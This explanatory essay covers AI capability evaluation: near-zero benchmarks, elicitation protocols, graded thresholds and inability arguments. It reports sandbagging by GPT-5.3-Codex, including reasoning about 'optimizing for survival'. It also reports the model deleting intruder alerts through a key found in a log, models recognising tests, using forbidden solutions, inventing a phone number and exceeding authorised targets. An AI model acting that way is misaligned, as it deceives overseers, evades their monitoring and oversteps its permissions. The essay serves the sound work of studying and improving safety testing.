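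### Benchmarks that started near zero

At first, the best models solved less than 2% of FrontierMath's problems. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had solved 25%, according to a call for proposals from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. The foundation added that OpenAI had run this test itself, had access to the benchmark and used far more computing power.

A rise like this can look more sudden than the progress behind it. If a benchmark starts at 0.5% and models improve steadily, by one unit of α(C − D) a month, the score on the logistic curve would be only about 4% after two months, but 22% after four and 67% after six.

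ZeroBench, a test of reasoning about images, was deliberately made so hard that no commercial model of the time could answer any of its 100 main questions. According to Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests for UK AISI's testing software, the aim was to be able to measure future models. ZeroBench also has 334 sub-questions, which could help researchers compare models that all fail the main ones.

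These launches suggest that a benchmark needn't show signs of life on its first day. Researchers can't use it to rank models until scores rise above the floor, but this may happen within months, and a low start delays saturation. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads the organisation's benchmarking team, recalls that it used to be almost too easy to make a benchmark that started at zero. His colleague Tom Adamczewski found this harder with MirrorCode, in which a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. He meant it to be very difficult, but models had mastered many of the early tasks before the benchmark was finished. They rebuilt one program of about 16,000 lines, which he speculates would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI.

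A benchmark can also last without starting near zero. GPQA is multiple choice, so scores could never start that low, but Burnham argues that models only really saturated it about two years after its makers wrote it at the end of 2023. He attributes this to the effort that went into it, since experts reviewed each question and tried to answer one another's.

Burnham thinks even a benchmark that is saturated on release has some value, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. At the other extreme, a benchmark can be useful without ranking models at all. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of problems that people have tried and failed to solve but whose solutions a computer can check. Solving even one would be a mathematical result in its own right. The benchmark is rather like a dangerous-capability evaluation, since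 the first success matters more than the average score.

### When a low score is misleading

Some low launch scores reflect how the benchmark's makers chose the tasks. shash42's *What does your benchmark actually measure?* gives the example of a maker who runs a leading model on a pool of tasks, discards the 70% that it solves and publishes the 30% that it fails. That model therefore scores 0% on the published benchmark. If its failures were pure bad luck, a new model of the same ability would score 70%. Real failures aren't pure luck, since some tasks are harder than others, but part of the later rise in scores could still come without any improvement in ability.

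Scores can also rise because models find a shortcut. shash42 discusses PostTrainBench, which gives an agent ten hours and one processor to train a small model. People read it as a measure of progress towards AI that improves itself. In most of their runs, the two best agents trained the small model on reasoning written by stronger models. A frontier developer can't do this because it has no stronger model to copy from. Early success on such a test would be a sign of life for a different ability from the one people are worried about.

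A score of zero is also ambiguous, because the test may be impossible. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* examines ProgramBench, a benchmark similar to MirrorCode on which leading models do very badly. A model has to recreate a program from its documentation and from running it, and a task counts as solved only if the new program passes every hidden test. For one program, which analyses biological sequences, the hidden tests cover two commands that the documentation doesn't mention, so a model could fail just because it didn't guess that they existed. One reader asked how well humans do, since a zero for models would mean little if people also scored zero.

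The rule that a program must pass every test also hides progress. A program with a 95% chance of passing each of 100 independent tests has only a 0.6% chance of passing them all. At 99% per test, that chance rises to 37%. The critique's proposed fix is to weight each test by its importance, so that a model loses little for missing an obscure feature.

Errors can more easily go unnoticed in a test that nobody passes, because a failure caused by a faulty task looks like any other failure. ProgramBench's developers seem to have caught some errors. According to a reader of the critique, the benchmark ignores about 10% of the tests for one program, apparently because even the reference solution fails them. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a faulty task could give a dangerous model a reassuring score of zero. Evaluators can reduce this risk by having a human expert complete the task first.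 Barnes told Filan that such checks are hardest for the most demanding tasks, because few people have the expertise and each trial takes a long time.

### Why the first successes matter

A success rate of 1% is almost useless for ranking models, but it may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

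**1 − (1 − *p*)^*n***

An attacker with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts (1 − 0.99^300). With a success rate of 0.1%, the attacker would need about 3,000 attempts for the same chance. At 10%, the threshold that Gekker and colleagues suggested for their example of an attack on infrastructure, 29 attempts would be enough. If a computer can run the attempts automatically, 300 may cost very little.

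Testers can easily miss a low success rate. If a model succeeds at a task 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that it will fail all of 100 attempts. That would barely affect a ranking of models, but a safety team might conclude that the model can't do the task.

In practice, attempts are often not independent. An average score of 1% could mean that a model has a 1% chance on every task, or that it always solves one task in 100 and never solves the others. In the second case, 300 attempts at one of the other tasks would all fail. This could happen if the model lacks a piece of knowledge and makes the same mistake each time. Defenders can also make later attempts less likely to succeed by noticing the first few and fixing the vulnerability.

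How much a low success rate protects people depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose one company in 100 has a flaw that the model can exploit. If an attacker is targeting one particular company and it doesn't have the flaw, trying again won't help. A criminal who will accept any victim can try 300 companies and expect to find about three with the flaw. Evaluators should therefore record the results for each task as well as the average.

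Failure may also cost the attacker something. Let *q* be the probability that a failed attempt leads to the attacker's arrest. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

- success, with probability *p*
- failure and arrest, with probability (1 − *p*)*q*
- failure without arrest, after which the attacker tries again

If the attacker never gives up, the probability of success before arrest is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*). With *p* = 1%, this is about 17% if *q* is 5% and about 50% if *q* is 1%.

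If the possible harm is equally bad, a 1% success rate is probably more alarming on a hacking task than on a laboratory task. Hackers can often retry with little effort or expense, and they usually find out at once whether they got in. Someone trying to grow a pathogen uses up materials and weeks of work on each attempt, and a novice may not be able to tell whether it worked.

### The hardest test first

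*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) summarises the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that evaluators should build tests that would unambiguously persuade policymakers and the public that a model is dangerous. He worries that if evaluators start with easy tests, sceptics will keep finding gaps in the evidence. When a model passes a test of biological knowledge, for example, sceptics reply that knowing facts is a long way from making a weapon. Evaluators then write a harder test, a later model passes it, and sceptics find another gap. If progress is fast, models may become dangerous before anyone has a test that would justify a step as costly as pausing development.

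Righetti would therefore begin with a test that nearly everyone would accept and work backwards from it. For biological weapons, he imagines a randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half of them have AI mentors, while the others can only search the internet. Each participant gets $50,000, perhaps three months, and access to a secure laboratory equipped like a garage lab. They have to find a suitable method, buy the equipment and learn the practical skills on their own.

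This is a strong case for a test that starts at zero. If every AI-assisted participant failed, the trial could not rank models, but people would know in advance what kind of success should change their minds. They would still have to agree on how high the success rate must be. Righetti asks whether 5% would be alarming enough, or whether it would take 50%. The comparison group's results matter too, because if both groups did well, society would have a serious problem that restricting the AI model would do little to solve.

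Righetti assumes that someone has to prove a model is dangerous before a developer must take costly precautions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* contrasts him with Miotti and Wasil, who would require developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety, as is common in other high-risk sectors. If governments adopted their rule, easier tests would become more useful. Passing one wouldn't prove that a model is dangerous, but the developer would have to produce better evidence of safety before going ahead. Without such a rule, a developer could dismiss the same result as inconclusive.

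In its call for proposals, Open Philanthropy asked for tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days or more, so that a high score would be unambiguous evidence of a serious risk. It also preferred finely graded scores to a simple pass or fail, and considered subtasks useful for telling weak performers apart. But to get a high score, a model should have to identify and connect the subtasks without supervision.

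### How partial credit gives a warning

A pass mark on its own gives no warning. Imagine an attack with five steps, all of which a model must complete. Evaluators can test each step separately by starting the model from the right point. Suppose that each new model is somewhat better at every step, that success on one step doesn't affect the chance of success on the next, and that a model passes if it completes the whole attack in half of its attempts.

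| Model | Success on each step | Success on the whole attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 3% | Fail |
| Second | 60% | 8% | Fail |
| Third | 70% | 17% | Fail |
| Fourth | 80% | 33% | Fail |
| Fifth | 90% | 59% | Pass |

A government that received only the last column would see four identical results, then a warning only after a model had crossed the threshold. The success rate on the whole attack gives some earlier warning, but a tester would need many attempts to measure a rate of 3% accurately. The success rates for single steps are high enough to measure from the start, and they rise with every model.

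The steps in a real attack are rarely equally difficult. A model may do four easy steps perfectly but be unable to do the fifth, so its partial-credit score of 80% exaggerates the danger. Once a later model can do the fifth step, success on the whole attack could jump from zero to nearly 100%. Open Philanthropy therefore preferred tasks that are critical bottlenecks or necessary difficult steps in a threat model. Giving credit for progress on the hardest step is more useful than giving it for completing all the easy ones.

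Another way to get graded results is to vary the size of the task. Adamczewski likes tests whose makers can raise the difficulty as far as they want without changing the set-up. In MirrorCode, the original program can have ten lines of code or, in principle, tens of millions. Models would show signs of life on the small programs and fail on the largest, so the same test could measure improvement now and continue to do so as models get better.

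### Where to put the warning line

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also favors milestones over a simple pass or fail. It adds that developers can't run evaluations constantly, so a model might cross a threshold between two tests. They therefore set a pass condition that a model should meet before it reaches the real threshold. They measure the safety buffer between the two in months or in "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method.

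*Safety Cases* (2024) gives another reason for a buffer. A developer may make an inability argument, that a model is safe to release because it cannot do the dangerous task. But people may later build better software around the model that enables it to do more. The developer's tests therefore have to show that the model is well below the dangerous level.

Still, not every model needs the hardest test. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* accepts easier tests as long as the developer is running the full evaluation properly by the time a model crosses a danger threshold. A developer could run cheap tests on every model and save a trial like Righetti's for one that does well on them.

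Shanghai AI Lab attaches a response to each stage. In Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a yellow line is an early-warning indicator and a red line is an intolerable threshold. They divide models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer can deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** the developer must strengthen safeguards and control deployment.
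- **Red:** the developer must suspend development, deployment or both.

The laboratory tested 18 models available by July 2025 and found that none had crossed a red line. None had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks either, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. The laboratory could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. If it had used only red lines, it would have recorded the same pass in all of these areas.

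The amount of warning depends on how well the tests cover the levels around the line. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, analyse this with a mathematical model. They place dangers on a single scale and assume that an AI system fails every test above its true level, *y*_t. Their estimate of the system's level is the highest one that any test detects. Let *r*(*u*) be the sensitivity of the available tests at level *u*. The probability that testers discover that a system has passed a threshold *y** is then:

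**1 − exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*)**, with the integral running from *y** to *y*_t

If the sensitivity is the same at every level, say *k*, the probability of detection becomes 1 − e^(−*k*(*y*_t − *y**)). With *k* = 1, this probability is zero when the system reaches the threshold, 63% one unit beyond it, and 95% three units beyond it. With *k* = 3, it reaches 95% after one unit. If there are no tests above the threshold, *k* is zero there, and testers never discover that the system has passed it.

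Setting a yellow line below the danger threshold means this delay starts before the system becomes dangerous. If the line is two units below the threshold and *k* = 1, evaluators have an 86% chance of having noticed that the system crossed it by the time the system becomes dangerous. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests near the current frontier, which keep the estimate up to date, and tests for more severe dangers, which limit how long a crossing can go unnoticed.

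Their model assumes that dangers come in a fixed order. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies a similar assumption behind many safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe. Developers assume that evaluators will observe precursor abilities before the dangerous ones appear. This assumption could fail if a model acquires the last missing skill suddenly or goes untested for too long. Even steady progress can be a problem if tests are infrequent. In the logistic curve example above, the score rose from 0.5% to 67% in six months. A developer that tested twice a year could find a model at the floor in one test and its successor far past any sensible warning line in the next.

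Righetti's approach and graded testing therefore work best together. Evaluators can design the hardest test first, so that people agree on what would count as danger, and then add easier tasks that show whether models are getting closer to passing it. The easier tasks need to show signs of life at the start because evaluators use them, like benchmarks, to measure improvement. Scores on the hardest test can stay at zero, provided that someone has shown the test is possible to pass.

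## Standard test conditions versus the most a model can do

A model can also score zero because the testers didn't bring out its full ability. People who use benchmarks can often accept this, as long as every model is tested under the same handicap. They fix the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts so that differences in score come from the models themselves. If one laboratory gave its model ten tries at each problem and another gave its model one, nobody could tell from the scores which model was better.

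A dangerous-capability evaluation has to estimate what a determined user could get from a model. Such a user can reword a failed request, add better tools, try again or, if they have a copy of the model, train it further. So a score from one fixed set-up is usually only a lower limit on what the model can do.

### Typical and maximal performance

Psychologists who test job applicants have long separated what people can do from what they usually do. Lee Cronbach drew this distinction in 1949, according to *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008). A test of maximum performance encourages candidates to score as high as they can. A test of typical performance measures "not what the person can do but what he does", as Cronbach put it in 1960. His example was an employee's courtesy, which matters on ordinary days, when she isn't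 on her best behaviour.

In 1988, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli extended the idea from selection tests to work itself. In their account, people perform at their maximum when they know someone is evaluating them, are told to try hard, and have a task short enough to stay focused on. Everyone is then trying, so differences in performance mostly reflect ability. Klehe and Latham examined this with 167 business students, whose classmates rated them as team players under typical and maximum conditions. The students' knowledge and skill predicted both typical and maximum performance, while their motivation predicted only typical performance.

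A dangerous-capability evaluation tests a model's maximum performance, while a propensity evaluation tests its typical performance. A standard benchmark fits neither description well, because its users want the model to do its best but only with the tools and attempts that the rules allow, which may be fewer than the model has in everyday use.

### METR's procedure

In 2024, METR published elicitation guidelines that spell out the kind of protocol Barnes described to Filan. METR wanted a score that reflects what people could plausibly get from a model with a moderate amount of further work, without the testers having to do all of that work themselves. It called its recommendations informed guesses, and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

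To give the model a fair chance, testers begin by training it to follow instructions and use tools, letting it reason before it acts, and giving it a command line and a way to handle tasks too long for its memory. If they have several versions of the model or harness, they use the one that scores highest.

Testers work out why the model fails on a development set of practice tasks, and they fix all the "spurious" failures. METR calls a failure spurious if it has nothing to do with ability and a simple fix would work on almost any task. For example, a bug may cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may do half the job and suggest that someone else finish it. Refusing on ethical grounds also counts as spurious, because a little further training would probably remove the refusal.

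Other failures, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. Testers make an honest attempt to reduce these "real" failures through training or a better harness. Sometimes a change that helps on one task hurts on another. For example, checking every step reduces mistakes but may use up the model's budget on a long task. METR lets testers either treat these trade-offs like spurious failures or look for a reasonable compromise on the practice tasks.

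The final score comes from a separate test set. If a spurious failure occurs there, the testers fix it and rerun the task, continue from the point of failure, or count the run as a success. They don't correct real failures, because otherwise they could keep adjusting the harness until it contained the answers to the test.

Next come checks for signs that something has gone wrong:

- A low success rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation.
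- Occasional success on very hard tasks suggests that a lucky guess is enough.
- Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated runs of one task suggest an ambiguous task or a crash.
- A much higher score on the practice tasks than on the test set suggests that the testers fitted the harness to the practice tasks.

Testers also read every run that scored below full marks and write down why, so that outsiders can check the explanation. METR suggests trying the whole procedure on a familiar model, or on a "password-locked" one, which has been trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure fails to uncover the hidden ability, testers have reason to doubt its results on other models.

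Finally, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough to cover later improvements. METR would check these declarations by having another team try to beat the score, and by comparing the model's later capabilities with the testers' projections.

A companion protocol from METR makes it possible to calculate how much a missed spurious failure can matter. It sorts tasks into seven levels, from a few minutes of human work to more than a week, with each level about four times as long as the one before. Testers add up the model's success rates on the seven levels to get a number *L* and convert it into a length of task in hours:

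***H* = 4^*L* / 60**

In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels and on none at the last two. This gives an *L* of 3.34 and an *H* of 1.7 hours. METR suggested, as a very cautious starting point, that a model scoring below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. If a bug in the harness spoiled one run in five at every level, *L* would fall to 2.67 and *H* to about 41 minutes, so the same model would appear to be below the one-hour threshold. If the bug affected all models equally, their ranking would not change.

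### From a test score to a limit on risk

Elicitation is one part of an argument that Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides into four steps. The paper defines a capability evaluation as producing an upper limit on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. In one example, a company lets an AI model write code and fears that the model will insert backdoors (hidden ways into the software).

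1. **Specify a risk metric.** The company counts the backdoors that the model inserts over the course of the deployment.
2. **Construct a proxy task.** Researchers write programming problems in which the model tries to insert backdoors while other systems monitor it.
3. **Elicit capabilities.** A red team prompts the model to carry out the most promising attacks.
4. **Extrapolate.** Researchers use the results to make a cautious estimate of how many backdoors the model might insert in real use.

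A benchmark doesn't need a risk metric or extrapolation, because people can rank models by their task results alone. In a safety evaluation, weak elicitation also makes the extrapolation unreliable, because even a careful statistical estimate would start from too low a number if the red team missed the best attack.

Redwood Research describes two common ways to elicit dangerous abilities. A developer can prompt a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, and can reuse that model for many tests. Alternatively, the developer can train the model on the specific dangerous task, which takes more work but may bring out an ability that prompting misses.

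Whether to test with or without refusals depends on the threat model. A test of the finished product, with all its safeguards, estimates what an ordinary customer could do. It is a much weaker guide to what someone could do by getting around the safeguards, or by stealing the model and training the refusals away. Developers therefore need clearly labelled results from both versions.

### What developers and institutes have done

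Published results from 2025 suggest that elicitation varied widely between teams. On part of RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, METR got 0.51 from the late-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic reported 0.21 for the same model and 0.24 for its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap between the two teams' results for one model was ten times the gap between Anthropic's results for two models, though Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's.

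The number of attempts can matter just as much. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, based on one attempt per task. When it later recalculated the result to allow several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. A single attempt is a fair basis for comparing models, but someone who can easily tell which of several outputs works will get results closer to the higher score.

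Some developers now also report how a model behaves with safeguards removed. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test measures propensity, so it doesn't establish that Astra is unable to attack other targets.

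By early 2026, METR had few tasks left that could show the limits of frontier models, which could reliably do all but about a dozen in its set. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. Its best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) points out that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 60 hours. The best estimate is the natural figure for ranking models, but a safety team that wants to be confident that a model is below a threshold has to compare the threshold with the 60-hour upper end.

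### One model, two harnesses

Scores on ordinary benchmarks, such as ARC-AGI-3, also depend on elicitation. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Scores depend on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, used a generic harness to make comparisons fair and a model's own weaknesses easy to see.

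GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers, puzzled by the score, read through the model's attempts. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest moves when the record of play grew too long. The researchers kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with "compaction", which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue from the summary. On the public set of games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only about a sixth as much text.

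In METR's terms, a large part of Sol's failure was spurious. ARC Prize responded in September 2026 by testing GPT-6 Astra both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its reasoning and uses compaction:

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
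|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run, so a small budget alone doesn't explain the low scores.

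ARC Prize uses the two harnesses for different purposes. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, so Astra's 62.7% can be compared with Sol's 7.8%. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it, and Astra scores 99.9% with it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which credits the new model with an improvement that came partly from the harness.

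OpenAI disagrees with using a generic harness, even to rank models. It recommends comparing models with retained reasoning and compaction turned on, because these settings are closer to real use. This makes sense for customers, who buy the model and its features together, but researchers who want to know whether the model itself has improved have more reason to hold the harness constant.

If ARC-AGI-3 tested a dangerous ability and had a threshold of 80%, a safety team that ran only the Standard harness would have placed Astra well below the threshold. The team would need the higher figure, since any attacker with access to the same features could use them. It would also have to consider harnesses that neither run included. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code in a third harness, the model built its own tools for each game, such as a maze solver and a program that predicted how patrols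 would move.

### Average performance and the upper limit

Even the best harness can't remove every obstacle that has little to do with ability. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what deployed AI can do. Scores can be too high because benchmark tasks must be precisely specified and automatically gradable, and developers can train models for tasks of that kind. But an agent that could do a task might also score zero because a CAPTCHA blocked it.

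Kapoor and colleagues' article, which also appeared in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, contrasts average performance with the upper limit of capability. Measuring an average requires dozens or hundreds of tasks, which have to be cheap and run without human help. To find the upper limit, researchers can give an agent one long task in the real world, plenty of resources and a person who helps with incidental obstacles, then read the record of what it did. Kapoor and colleagues call this an open-world evaluation. In one earlier example, an Anthropic researcher spent about $20,000 having Claude write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run.

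For their own first experiment, they asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They first ran two rehearsals to find faults in the set-up, without contacting Apple's review system. In the real run, the agent took 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on having the agent check every five minutes whether Apple had replied.

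The agent made two notable mistakes. It couldn't find login details that the researchers had already given it, so one of them had to step in, and it invented a phone number for the reviewers. On a benchmark that allowed no help, the agent would probably have failed at the login step, but a spammer would have to solve that problem only once. The researchers concluded that agents were very close to publishing apps unaided. They warned Apple four weeks before publishing their findings, since spammers might soon submit apps by the thousand.

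Kapoor and colleagues don't recommend using open-world evaluations to rank agents, because one agent may do better than another on a single run through luck, and the internet changes between runs. Human help also makes it harder to say what the agent achieved, so they want testers to state in advance what help they will allow and to record each instance. Open-world evaluations therefore share the main weakness of elaborate safety tests, which is that another team can't easily reproduce the result.

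### Who gains from a low score

OpenAI's researchers had good reason to investigate Sol's poor result on ARC-AGI-3, because it made their model look worse than they thought it was. A developer has less reason to look for a fault behind a low score on a test for bioweapons or hacking, because fixing it would raise the score, which might delay the release or require expensive safeguards. A company could therefore unintentionally underestimate its models by investigating unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones.

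METR raises the concern that a developer might deliberately adjust a model to fail the specific tasks in an evaluation while keeping most of the underlying ability. Active elicitation makes this harder, since outside testers who work to improve the model may recover what the developer suppressed. Testers may exclude or repeat runs because of spurious failures, but if the total score is much lower afterwards, METR treats this as evidence of gaming.

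Developers sometimes have an incentive to report a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra lists a perfect score on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, alongside its results in mathematics and puzzle games. Companies that defend networks will pay for a model that can find flaws in them. A developer might therefore want to show customers a high score and a regulator a low one, and outsiders should check whether both came from equally careful testing.

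### When a model recognises the test

Models may also fail to show what they can do. Redwood Research lists three possible reasons this could happen even in a version trained never to refuse. The model may deliberately underperform (sandbagging), retain some aversion to harmful tasks, or imitate a person's approach when another strategy would suit the model better.

Training removes a habit more reliably when the habit appears on many tasks, because the developer has more chances to correct it. Sandbagging on only a few important tests could therefore survive training, but it might also be easier to notice, since a model that failed unusually easy tasks in one field would have a suspicious pattern of results. Redwood Research's article described the models of its time as barely capable of the necessary reasoning, so it was mainly a warning about later models.

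Models' ability to recognise tests has since become a practical problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Kapoor and colleagues cite work by Anthropic, Apollo Research and OpenAI in which frontier models recognised tests and sometimes changed their behaviour.

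In Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli's account, people do their best partly because they know that someone is evaluating them. A model might do worse for the same reason. Kapoor and colleagues consider it increasingly hopeless to hide a test from a frontier model, so they told their agent that it was taking one. They worried that it would otherwise avoid asking for permitted help and so look less able than it was. They also argue that recognizing the test matters less in capability tests than in tests of how a model behaves, because an agent that completes a task has the ability whether or not it knew about the test. But a failure could still be deliberate, which is a problem for any inability argument.

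### How much effort is enough

One objection to elicitation is that it has no clear stopping point, and a tester who helps enough is no longer measuring the model. An experiment by Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators, which Kapoor and colleagues describe, supports this concern. They asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Without help, both agents failed and produced solutions that cheated. With human guidance, one succeeded, and its network could carry out computations it had not been trained on.

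As with Gekker and colleagues' scoring rule, which result matters depends on the threat model. The unaided failure is relevant when the threat is an agent acting alone, and the guided success is relevant when it is an expert working with an agent. In the second case, researchers would still need to know how far the expert could have got without the agent.

Redwood Research decides how much testing effort is enough by comparing the testers with the people they stand in for. A red team of 100 full-time contractors, for example, would probably have more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model. If that team can't get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists are unlikely to. The comparison doesn't work for a model that anyone can download, since no red team can match the combined efforts of everyone who will work on it. A developer that keeps the model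 on its own secure servers can repeat the tests whenever better methods appear, and respond if the results get worse.

METR's protocol also sets practical limits. It gives the model a computing budget of at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task, and has testers consider whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the result. Testers therefore have to find the improvements that a competent team would soon make and leave a margin for the rest, but they don't have to find the best possible harness.

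Nobody knows in general how large that margin should be. OpenAI nearly tripled Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with two settings it already used in its own products and no new training, so a margin of 50% would have been far too small. A developer that releases a model for download also has to allow for any further training by others, and can't withdraw the model if the margin proves too small.

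## What low and high scores prove

Suppose a developer has followed METR's procedure by fixing spurious failures, trying several harnesses and leaving a margin for later improvements, and its model still fails a test of a dangerous ability. The developer would like to conclude that the model is safe to release. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan, then at METR, describes how companies implicitly relied on low benchmark scores in this way. The assumption was that a model that does badly on a biology quiz can hardly help anyone make a bioweapon.

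This is the inability argument, and it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model can cause the harm only if it can do the test task.
2. The testers got the model to do as well as it would for anyone they are worried about, or when acting on its own.
3. The model failed.
4. Therefore, the model can't cause the harm.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows, but the reverse argument doesn't work. Navigating a ship requires being able to read a chart, yet many people who can read a chart couldn't navigate a ship. Similarly, a model that passes the test may lack something else that the harm requires.

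### Whether the harm requires the task

OpenAI tried to establish the first premise for hacking by studying past attacks. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers the model's abilities and safety tests, describes two routes to severe harm. A model could automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI found that every past incident of either kind had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It chose a test for each skill. A model that fails one lacks something all of those attackers needed, so OpenAI calls passing all three "necessary but not sufficient" for its High level of hacking capability.

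The weakness of this approach is that a model may find another route. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, the model has to steal a secret string from a simulated network monitored for intruders. GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alerts, and the system stopped it from finishing. The model then found a key in a log file, used it to get into the monitoring system, deleted the alerts and took the string. OpenAI hadn't intended this, so it removed the key, and the model failed the corrected scenario. But OpenAI described the trick as realistic. A company might well leave a key in a log file, so the recorded failure doesn't show that the model couldn't steal data from a real network.

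In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warn that evaluators can test only the routes to harm they have thought of. A model might find others because its training material is very different from what any person reads. They also worry that a model that narrowly fails separate tests of each skill a task requires might pick up what it lacks from information it comes across while working.

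### One success and many failures

A success is usually stronger evidence than a failure. A model that breaks into a test server once can break into that server with those tools, but a model that fails a hundred times might still succeed with a different prompt or better software. Barnett and Thiergart therefore say that evaluations establish a lower bound on what a model can do.

A high score can also mislead. A program that contained only the questions in a biology test and their correct answers would get full marks but couldn't answer any other question. Language models don't work like this, but a tester who saw only the score couldn't tell the difference. The tester can treat the score as evidence of a wider ability only with some reason to think the model would do about as well on new questions. Using new, unpublished tasks helps, and so does reading how the model reached its answers.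 For example, when Anthropic reviewed Claude Opus 4.6's attempts to speed up some low-level code, it found that in two parts of the test the model had consistently used solutions that the instructions ruled out.

A program that recognised the test questions could answer them badly and use its full ability on everything else. It would fail every time, so repeating the test would never reveal the problem. No known model does this so thoroughly, but Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases, the model reasoned explicitly about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

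Even if a model is doing its best, a few failures prove little. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and that the attempts are independent. The probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the failures:

**95% upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)**

A tester who sees no successes in 10 attempts gets an upper limit of about 26%. If the true rate were higher than that, 10 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. With no successes in 100 attempts, the limit falls to about 3%. To bring it below 1%, the tester needs about 300 attempts with no successes, the same number that gave an attacker with a 1% success rate a 95% chance of getting in. OpenAI ran each of its network scenarios 16 times and counted one success as a pass, so a failed scenario leaves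 an upper limit of about 17%.

This calculation accounts for chance but not for a poor test set-up. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. In the original test, the model exploited 5% of one common type of memory error. When another team built better software around it, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. A tester who had seen 5 successes in 100 attempts with the original software would have calculated an upper limit of about 10%, and more attempts at the same success rate would have moved that limit closer to 5%.

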